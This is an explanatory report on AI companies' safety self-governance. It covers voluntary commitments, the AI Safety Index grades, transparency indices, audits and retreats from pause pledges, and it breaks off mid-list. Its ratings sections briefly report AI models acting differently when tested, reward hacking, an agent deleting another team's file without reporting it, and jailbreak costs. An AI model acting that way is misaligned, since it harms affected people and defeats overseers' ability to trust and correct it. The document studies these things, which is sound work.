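# AI safety grades, disclosure and independent audits, and public trust in AI companies' self-governance

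## AI companies' self-governance and the outside checks on it

Self-governance means that an industry sets its own safety rules and checks its own compliance, with little or no legal compulsion. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models or ones close to them, do most of their safety work this way. Each company decides which dangers to test for, runs the tests, judges the results, decides whether to release the model, and writes the public account of what it did. Outsiders judge this arrangement mainly through published safety grades, the companies' own disclosures, and independent audits.

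### How a company governs itself

A company sets out its rules in a *safety framework*, a published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a danger threshold. A model might reach one if it could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. The company might respond by tightening security to prevent theft of the model, or by adding safeguards to the version customers use. Companies began publishing these policies in September 2023, and twelve had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models.

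Before a release, staff run the tests, sometimes with invited outsiders, and compare the results with the thresholds. An executive then usually decides whether to release the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management standards. Most companies hedged their critical commitments with conditional phrases and left the final decision with executives. Few documented a risk officer, a board risk committee or an internal audit team with explicit responsibility for AI safety. Alongside the model, the company publishes a *system card*, a report it writes itself that describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

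There are decent reasons to let AI companies govern themselves. They know their models better than anyone else, and they can rewrite a policy much faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most governments struggle to hire and keep people with the necessary expertise. Even Rost (2026), a severe critic, grants in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that the companies have put more into safety than any law required.

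Self-governance creates a conflict of interest. A company that has built an expensive model wants to sell it, but it also employs the people who would have to delay the release if the model weren't ready. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead on time.

Rost takes the objection further, arguing that forced disclosure, the standard remedy for corporate secrecy, would mostly yield more of an AI company's own interpretation, because the company also defines what "safe" means, runs the evaluations and interprets them. Rost rated six oversight arrangements for AI on six requirements from political theory, and the voluntary commitments failed four, the worst result in the group. The ratings come from one analyst, and Rost concedes that six cases cannot show whether the weakness comes from the commitments being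 voluntary or from the models being so capable. The main observation does not depend on the ratings, though. Under a voluntary commitment, nobody outside the company can make it change, delay or withdraw a model. California's SB 53, which passed in 2025, requires frontier companies to report incidents, but Rost notes that it gives no authority over deployment.

### What the companies promised in 2023 and 2024

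Many later grades and audits measure companies against two sets of promises. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the eight commitments in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They promised to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and to share information about risks with governments, researchers and each other. They would protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and make it easy for outsiders to report vulnerabilities. They would also develop ways to mark AI-generated content, report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do, prioritise research on harms to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir,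 made the same commitments that September, in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

Some of these promises are much easier for outsiders to check than others. Anyone can see whether a company published a report on its model, but only people inside the company can tell how well it guards the model's weights. It is hard to say what would count as breaking a promise to help with society's greatest challenges. The White House set no penalty for breaking the promises and appointed nobody to check whether companies kept them.

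Sixteen companies made more exact promises at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced it, and explain what the company would do if a model reached one. In the extreme, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The signatories included companies outside the United States, such as Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates.

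The Seoul text still leaves most of the judgment with the signatories. A company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and goes ahead if it judges that the remaining risk falls below them. It promises to be open with the public unless that would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the benefit to society. It may change its approach if it publishes its reasons. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the agreement in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), and added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it. Separate research examines how far the companies kept either set of promises.

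### Who relies on the claims, and why few can check them

Several groups have a stake in whether a company's safety claims are true. Members of the public bear the risks, even if they never use a chatbot. Policymakers have to decide whether to legislate or let the companies govern themselves. A business that builds a product on another company's model inherits that model's faults, and Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a business is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. Investors and insurers need to price the risk, though some insurers have given up trying and exclude AI-related harms from their policies.

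Almost none of these people can check a claim for themselves. Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021), in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, described this gap well before the current generation of models: the evidence sits with the developer, and users have no route to it. Some of the secrecy is legitimate. A company that explained in detail how its model might assist a chemical attack would be assisting one. Other obstacles would remain even if companies published far more:

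- The public product may be the wrong thing to examine. Brundage and colleagues note that a developer might use a dangerous system only internally, or offer a version with fewer guardrails to selected customers.
- Reading the evidence takes expertise. Someone has to judge whether a test measures what the company takes it to measure, and whether the result would hold outside the test.
- A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but cannot prove that it lacks one, as Rost stresses. Some models can also detect that a test is under way and behave differently during it.

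A person who has had a thousand useful conversations with a model has learned something about how it behaves in ordinary use, but very little about whether it would help a competent criminal. Most people therefore have to rely on someone else's report, so it matters a good deal who wrote it and what they had access to.

### Grades, disclosures and audits

A *safety grade* is a letter or score that an outside body gives a company or model for its safety practices or test results. A prominent example is the AI Safety Index, which gives companies letter grades. *Disclosure* is safety information, such as a safety framework or system card, that a company publishes about itself by choice or because a law requires it. In an *independent audit*, an outside body uses non-public information to check a company's safety claims or practices.

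| Instrument | Who produces the information | Who sees the raw evidence | Who can suppress the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety grade | An outside body, largely from what companies publish | The company alone, unless the grader runs its own tests on the public model | Nobody can block the grade, but a company can leave graders less to work from |
| Disclosure | The company | The company alone | The company, except where a law requires publication |
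| Independent audit | An outside body | The auditor, as far as the company grants access | Often the company, through the terms of the contract |

Graders have the most freedom to publish and generally the least information. When they score documents, they can assess only what the company chose to write down. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* acknowledges that its scores cannot show whether a company follows its framework, and that a company with few public commitments may have better internal processes than one with many. A low grade can therefore reflect either poor practice or limited disclosure.

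Auditors may see a great deal, but on the company's terms. Developers usually grant access through one-off confidential contracts, and Brundage and colleagues found that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. As of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. Frontier AI auditing did not yet exist at that point by the paper's demanding definition, which requires "deep, secure access to non-public information", although a few early reviews came close enough to count as first steps.

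Since then audits have become central to American policy. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described it as a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls, within a framework that remains self-regulatory. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) notes that the pact has no legal force and names no auditors. In December, Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reported that the companies had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. The word "external" doesn't specify what the auditors will see or whether they can publish a finding their client dislikes.

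### Trust and trustworthiness

Companies and governments often present audits and disclosures as ways to build trust. The White House filed four of its eight commitments under the heading "Earning the Public's Trust". The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued for years that the sensible aim is to trust the trustworthy and not others. As she put it in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life".

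Trust is an attitude people have toward a company, while trustworthiness is whether the company does what they rely on it to do. Either can exist without the other, and O'Neill gives an example of each in *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009). Savers and professionals trusted the financier Bernard Madoff with more and more money while he was running a fraud. Some parents in Britain and Germany lost trust in the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella, which deserved it, and exposed their children to measles because they wrongly thought the injection more dangerous than the disease. A campaign to raise trust would have made Madoff's clients worse off, and suspicion did not help the parents.

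An opinion poll therefore cannot show whether a company is safe. A pollster can find out fairly easily whom people trust, but it is much harder to find out who is trustworthy because, as O'Neill observes, untrustworthy people have to hide it for their deception to work. Her reading of the polls has changed. In the 2009 lecture, she described trust as declining as accountability systems multiplied. *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017) reports that trust had changed little in recent years. The argument does not depend on either account being right.

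O'Neill says people should look for honesty, competence and reliability. For an AI company, competence would mean that its tests can catch a dangerous model. Honesty would mean that it reports what the tests found, including unfavorable results. Reliability would mean that it does both again for the next model, even when a rival is about to launch. A company could have one of these qualities and lack another. For example, it could publish an honest system card based on poor tests, which would be of little use.

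Transparency alone is not enough, because much of the published material may be unintelligible to the people who need it. Simplifying it has a drawback too. O'Neill's example is the school league table, which anyone can read but which treats a good mark in one subject as equal to a good mark in any other. A letter grade for AI safety involves the same tradeoff, since somebody had to decide how much a strong security policy should offset weak testing.

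In O'Neill's account, an audit is worthwhile when it gives the institution a reason to behave better and gives non-experts evidence they can use. It may do one without the other; for example, an audit could push a company to fix a serious flaw without the public learning anything from it. Avin and colleagues add that people must have grounds to trust the auditor and that a failed audit must have consequences.

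O'Neill trusts a shop that takes back socks with no questions asked, because the shop has made itself vulnerable to her. An AI company can make itself vulnerable in a similar way by letting an auditor choose what to examine and publish the conclusions without the company's approval. If the company can veto publication, a favourable report is much weaker evidence, because readers cannot know whether an unfavourable one would have been published.

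## How AI companies are graded on safety

The best-known safety grades come from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. It has published four editions of its AI Safety Index since November 2024. In the latest, *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), none of the nine companies scored above a C+.

### How the index arrives at a grade

Staff at the institute gather evidence on 37 indicators in six domains:

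- Risk assessment (6 indicators): which dangerous abilities the company tested its flagship model for, and whether outsiders took part.
- Current harms (9): results on public safety benchmarks, watermarking, privacy, serious incidents and military work.
- Safety frameworks (4): how well the company's published framework identifies, measures, treats and governs risk.
- Existential safety (4): plans and research for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
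- Governance and accountability (4): the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information sharing (10): openness about how models should behave, voluntary codes signed, incident reporting and positions on regulation.

Most of the evidence comes from public documents such as system cards, research papers and news reports. In April 2026, to fill gaps, the institute emailed the companies 35 survey questions about matters they rarely disclose, such as whistleblowing and outside testing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, the French company Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI did not. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June and gave it to seven volunteer reviewers, among them the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance institute at Oxford.

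Reviewers grade only the domains they know about, giving each company a letter grade based on a written scale. In existential safety, for example, a C means a basic strategy with few measurable safeguards, and an F means no credible strategy. Reviewers decide how much weight to give each indicator, so one might grade mainly on a company's tests for biological weapons and another on whether outsiders could examine the model before release. The institute converts the letters to numbers (4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A-, and so on down to 0 for an F). It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domains to get the overall score.

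Because every domain counts equally, an indicator tends to matter more in a domain that has few of them. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing. If reviewers weighed the indicators within each domain evenly, whistleblowing would make up an eighth of the overall grade, while military use, one of nine indicators of current harm, would make up less than a fiftieth.

### The scores

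The table shows the July 2026 results alongside those in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) from the previous July and its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). The first edition, in November 2024, covered six companies.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
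| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | 0.33 | F |

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's scores rose in the second half of 2025, and the top three companies' scores have barely changed since. Small changes probably mean little, because the institute keeps changing its indicators and reviewers. It used 33 indicators and six reviewers in July 2025, 35 indicators and eight reviewers that December, and 37 indicators and seven reviewers in July 2026. DeepSeek's score rose from 0.37 to 1.02 and then fell to 0.47, all within a year. That swing could reflect real changes in its safety work or just a change of reviewers.

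Even the leading companies lost marks for basic omissions. Reviewers noted that no company had run a trial to measure how much its flagship model helps a person do harm, and that almost none had its safety tests independently reviewed. In the current harms category, xAI failed after reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors. Alibaba Cloud got a higher grade (C-) than Meta (D-) because its benchmark results were better than reviewers expected and Meta had lost a $375 million jury verdict over children's safety.

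Anthropic's overall score held steady between December and July, but its grades fell in risk assessment and information sharing and rose in the other four domains. Its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-, which is puzzling because one reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its pledge to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel may have given more weight to the new document's detail than to the lost pledge, or the other reviewers may have disagreed with this one.

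### How much a C+ depends on the choice of domains

Anthropic's letters were C+ for risk assessment, B- for current harms, B- for safety frameworks, D+ for existential safety, B for governance and B+ for information sharing. In numbers:

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 2.55

The published score is 2.66. It differs from the average of the letter grades because the institute averages the exact domain scores, which the letters only approximate. The published score is higher than the letter average for all nine companies, so the institute seems to round down when it assigns letters. That would also explain why 2.66 earned a C+ (2.3) although it is much closer to a B- (2.7).

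Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04 points. If all seven reviewers marked all six domains, a company would receive 42 marks, and raising one by a full letter would add about 0.024 to its overall score. Two such increases would have given Anthropic a B-. Some reviewers skipped some domains, so one might have been enough.

The choice of domains affects the grades more than rounding does. Without existential safety, Anthropic's domain grades average 2.80, a B-. With existential safety counted twice, they average 2.37. The institute includes the domain because it considers planning for existential risks urgent and thinks the leading governance frameworks neglect it. Someone who finds loss of control far-fetched could reasonably leave the domain out. The top four companies stay in the same order either way, so the ranking depends less than the grades do on how existential safety is counted.

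Existential safety lowers every leading company's overall grade. In this category, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six companies got an F. The index's written findings mention a maximum of C-, but the highest grade on the scorecard is D+. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing the risk "sensible but entirely inadequate".

Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are also awkward choices because they involve the institute's own projects. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and the other records whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The institute had recruited celebrities and politicians to sign that statement, according to *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025). Z.ai's chief executive was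 the only leader of the nine companies to sign. Reviewers could ignore both indicators, but a company can gain credit for cooperating with the institute and for agreeing with it.

### What the grades can miss

The institute acknowledges the index's limits. It has to assume that companies' official reports are true, so a company that lied convincingly would score well. It also leaves out how well companies protect their model weights.

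In the institute's scoring of whistleblower policies, poor disclosure can be mistaken for poor practice, a problem the institute acknowledges. Staff rated each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items and gave a zero wherever they found no information. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6 and OpenAI 5.4. Mistral averaged 0.5, even though it says it has a formal policy and an anonymous reporting channel, so its score doesn't show whether the policy is any good. A decent written policy doesn't guarantee decent conduct, either. Meta averaged 4.7 while enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, who faces a $50,000 fine for each breach.

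The reviewers disagreed about how to interpret a lack of information. Some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation there. All three companies got an F for governance, but readers can't tell how close the panel came to another grade, because the institute keeps individual marks confidential so that reviewers will be candid. An average of C could come from seven reviewers who all chose C or from a panel split between A and F. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by contrast, gives quotations and reasoning for all 780 of its scores in an appendix, so a company can point to the exact judgment it disputes.

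The Future of Life Institute's politics are another concern. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several reviewers share its worries. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. Another, the machine learning researcher David Krueger, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible plans "scandalous" in a comment published with the results. The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but accepts that their backgrounds shape their judgment.

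A strict panel would lower every company's grade but affect the ranking less. Reviewers' views could still distort the ranking, because the indicators include a company's stance on AI regulation and its leaders' willingness to warn of catastrophe. Reviewers criticised Mistral's leaders for playing down frontier risk, so the company will have lost marks for good judgment if those leaders turn out to be right.

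Mistral's own complaint concerned its practice of releasing its models' weights, which lets any business download a model, retrain it and add controls. It told Axios that this allows businesses to build the safeguards they need, and that a handful of companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. The complaint has some force, because one indicator measures whether a developer prevents customers from removing safeguards by retraining the model, which is very hard to do once the weights are public.

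The index does give some credit for openness, because open weights let outside researchers study a model closely. Openness can't explain most of Mistral's low marks, since Z.ai also releases its weights and scored more than twice as high. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 but has not published the safety framework it promised there. It also has no public whistleblower policy and skipped the survey.

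Comparisons with Chinese companies are also difficult. The Future of Life Institute warned in 2025 that its index measures self-governance and public disclosure, which are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture and less necessary where the law already regulates AI. In 2026 it gave the reviewers a summary of Chinese rules for each domain, but they still described deferring entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity".

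### Whether other raters agree

SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, was at least as harsh. In 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, and rated none of them better than "weak". Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both slipped since its first round in October 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI also lead the AI Safety Index, but Google DeepMind ranks above Meta there.

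This agreement is less impressive because the raters borrow from each other. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for safety frameworks, although its own reviewers did the scoring. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* adapted its criteria from work by SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, and colleagues. The paper takes its benchmark from nuclear power, aviation and finance, on the grounds that people may expect the same level of assurance from AI companies. Raters who start from that standard will tend to find the same shortcomings.

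A percentage means little without the rubric behind it, because different standards give very different scores. An early scoring of companies' safety policies by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence gave Google DeepMind 75% and Meta 48%, before Google DeepMind had published its safety framework. SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 20% after it had published one. Because the standards differed, the drop does not show that Google DeepMind became less safe.

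METR compared twelve companies' safety policies without grading them, by counting which elements appear in each. All twelve have provisions on accountability, eight describe conditions for halting development plans, and seven cover how testers should draw out a model's full abilities. Counting leaves less room for opinion than grading, but it doesn't measure how good a provision is. For example, METR counts xAI among the companies with accountability provisions, while the AI Safety Index's reviewers found that xAI had no defined decision-making authority and no oversight body. In the July 2026 grades, xAI's weak framework earned it a D, only slightly better than the D- that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got for publishing none.

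These raters work mainly from documents. Others test the models themselves, and a company can't improve those results by writing a better policy. The research organisation FAR.AI attacked four models under identical conditions and estimated what it would cost to make each one reliably help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300.

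In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a much larger public record of test results, with 17 benchmarks and results for 78 models. Gray Swan's researchers write the tests and keep the questions private so that they don't end up in training data. One benchmark measures *reward hacking*, in which an AI agent finds a shortcut to a good score without properly doing the job. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and that testers repeat each variant five times. In one run, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

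The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were near the bottom, which would seem to count against Mistral's argument. But the two worst models were closed, with Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. The headline of Whitehead's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026), which has open models "faring worst", is therefore wrong about the bottom of this table.

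Google has a safety grade of C, but its models cheated at very different rates. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A business choosing a model would learn far more from these test results than from the company's grade.

The test results also need interpretation, because attackers can try more than once. Gray Swan found that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, at least one of twenty would succeed about 25% of the time against Astra and 69% of the time against Neon. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figures could be higher or lower.

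It is less obvious what cheating on ordinary tasks reveals about catastrophic risk. Cawley (2026) argues for a connection in the headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. InternetUA cites some evidence for it from August 2026 Anthropic research, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, which also launched in December 2026, is narrower and measures whether a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a score built from four public evaluations and one of the company's own, which tries common tricks for getting around refusals. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would come first. Refusals still count for more in the final score. The company deliberately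 starts with harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out contested subjects such as bias and manipulation.

The index's treatment of open models raises Mistral's objection again. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models without safety filters, as a determined attacker would. This is a fair test of misuse, but it is less informative about a business that adds filters before letting customers use the model. The index's independence is also open to question. Nvidia and Microsoft, which both develop AI models, helped write the list of risks behind it, and industry partners identified the harms of most concern. Gray Swan also supported that work, so even the two new testers have ties to each other.

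The evidence is strongest for the highest- and lowest-rated companies. Raters place Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of xAI whether they read policies, attack safeguards or watch for cheating by models, and this agreement is somewhat persuasive because the methods use different evidence. Google is harder to place. It comes third in the AI Safety Index and fourth in SaferAI's ratings, and its models range from fairly good to the worst of all in Gray Swan's cheating test. None of these ratings establishes how safe a company would have to be to deserve a particular grade, such as a B.

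### Whether grades change companies

The Future of Life Institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". This requires press coverage, which its grades have received. In the *Los Angeles Times* article *Mostly low grades for tech firms on AI safety efforts*, Lee (2025) asked whether AI companies were keeping humanity safe and answered "Don't bet on it". The article's photograph showed Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which had the highest score. Kulp joked that no company would want to stick its report card on the fridge. After the 2026 edition, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index* led with the winner, while eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) emphasized the low top grade.

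The same C+ can therefore work as praise or as an embarrassment. Readers can also easily mistake it for a grade on a product. eWeek warned that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs. A caption in The Independent had described the December 2025 results as ratings of ChatGPT and Gemini, but the panel had graded the companies that make them.

Max Tegmark, who leads the institute, told Axios in July 2026 that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. As evidence, he said that more than half of them had answered it, whereas at first there had been little or no interest. "It shows that they care," he said. Tegmark has an obvious interest in the index having influence, and no company has publicly confirmed his account in the coverage of the index.

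Participation has risen, though not steadily. In July 2025, three of the seven companies graded answered (OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI). Five of eight answered that December. In the institute's own press release, *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*, Cumming (2025) called this a win for transparency. In July 2026, five of nine answered, including Meta for the first time, but xAI stopped answering.

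Filling in a survey takes little effort, and it can raise a company's grade without making anything safer. Meta rose two places in the first edition for which it answered the survey, and xAI fell three places when it stopped answering. Two of xAI's biggest drops were in governance (from D to F) and information sharing (from C to D), the domains that depend most on what a company chooses to reveal. Real changes in conduct probably played a part as well, but it's impossible to tell from the grades how much was due to conduct and how much to disclosure.

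Whistleblower policies provide better evidence. In July 2025 only OpenAI had published its full policy, and the Future of Life Institute advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to do the same. By December, according to the institute, Anthropic had promised to publish its policy soon, and Google DeepMind had shared details of its own through the survey. In his interview with Kulp, Tegmark cited Google's openness as a sign of progress. By July 2026 Anthropic had published its policy and Meta had described its own in the survey, but xAI had still made nothing public.

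The timing fits Tegmark's claim, but companies also faced other pressures to publish whistleblower policies. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in September 2025, requires frontier developers to give employees an anonymous way to report dangers. The European Union's code of practice for AI models, which Anthropic signed, lists publishing a whistleblower policy as an example of healthy risk culture. OpenAI published its policy only after journalists had exposed its restrictive non-disparagement clauses. The index probably gave Anthropic one more reason to publish, and perhaps made it publish sooner. A stronger conclusion would require internal documents or a comparison with similar companies that nobody graded.

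Companies have followed the institute's more demanding advice less often. In July 2025 the institute told Zhipu AI to publish the safety framework it had promised in Seoul, and a year later the company still had not done so. The institute also asked every company for a first concrete plan to control the superhuman AI it hoped to build, but in 2026 the reviewers still found no explicit strategy, even at the three leaders. Over the same period, four of the graded companies weakened or dropped pledges to pause development.

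## What companies disclose and whether they keep their promises

Frontier AI companies publish far more about safety than they did in 2023. Besides safety frameworks and system cards, some now issue *risk reports*, which are periodic arguments about how much risk their models pose and why. Some also report incidents in which a model did something it should not have done. Companies write all of these documents themselves, so the documents are better evidence of what a company has promised than of what it does.

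### What companies publish and what they leave out

OpenAI's safety overview for its GPT-6 Astra model is a fairly detailed example of disclosure. OpenAI says it isolated the model more strictly, monitored everything it did (including its written reasoning), and required it to pass an *alignment* evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, before staff could use it. It also reports that Astra is much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at resisting jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. Readers learn which dangers worry OpenAI and what it did about them, but they largely have to take the company's word that the tests were hard enough.

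In August 2026, Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). An argument that long is useful because it gives critics plenty to challenge, but Anthropic chose the evidence in it.

The broadest measure of what companies leave out is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other institutions have published three times since 2023. It covers much more than safety. A company can earn up to 100 points for disclosing what went into its flagship model (such as data and computing power), the model's capabilities and risks, and how people use it after release. For the latest edition, seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, submitted reports on their own models. The index team wrote the reports for the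 other six, including Anthropic and xAI, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

AI companies' average transparency score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. It then fell to 40 in December 2025, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). IBM scored highest, with 95. xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14, and Stanford HAI found that neither disclosed anything about its training data, its models' risks or what it does to reduce them. Almost none of the 13 companies revealed much about their models' effects on society or the environment.

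Part of the fall comes from changes to the index, which added new companies and new questions. The new companies can't explain all of it, because the eleven companies other than xAI and Midjourney would still average about 45. It is harder to say how much of the remaining drop comes from tougher questions and how much from companies disclosing less.

Companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclose the most. On data, computing power and other inputs, they scored about five times as many points as the rest, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Business customers may ask more questions before they buy. The best-known frontier companies scored in the middle. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) suggests this is because they want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but gain little from a very high one. A high score doesn't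 mean a model is safe, since a company could earn most of the points by fully describing a dangerous model.

### Scoring companies against the White House and Seoul commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), scored 16 companies on the eight promises of 2023. They wrote a detailed rubric for each promise and looked for public evidence that the company had kept it. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. The average was 52% according to the published abstract and 54% according to the full text.

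Companies scored worst on the promise to protect model weights from theft, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. As with the safety grades, a zero may reflect secrecy rather than weak security. But a company could publish the security standard it meets and let an outsider confirm it. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies back their commitments with disclosures that others can verify.

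This study and the transparency index share two researchers, Rishi Bommasani and Kevin Klyman, and both rely on public evidence, so they are less independent of each other than they look. Klyman took a job at Google after the team had settled the 2025 index scores.

The central promise companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, to publish a safety framework, is easier to check. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR found only twelve companies that had published one, so at least four of the sixteen signatories, including Mistral and Z.ai, had failed to do so.

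Whether a company follows its framework is much harder to establish, because the company usually interprets its own text. In early 2026 critics accused OpenAI of releasing a model without misalignment safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous". It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously over long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to measure. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reported that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler thought the wording was clear, and noted that no independent body could settle the matter before a launch.

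Under OpenAI's reading, the company may never have to apply a safeguard that depends on an ability it can't measure.

Google's update to the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3 that February raised a similar question. Google's framework commits it to new safety evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities". The updated mode scored 84.6% on a hard reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Most people would call that improvement meaningful, but the framework leaves the decision to Google.

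### How four companies retreated from pledges to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy contained the best-known pledge of this kind. In the passage PC Gamer quoted, Anthropic accepted that it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Semafor described the pledge as a binary trigger, under which Anthropic would stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe.

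In version 3.0 of the policy, from early 2026, Anthropic removed the explicit references to pausing. It now promises to put safeguards in place, publish its safety evaluations and explain how it manages the risks. An executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member defended flexible responses as better than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

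The other three companies had also written stopping points into their frameworks:

- OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, ruled out further development of a model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protection.
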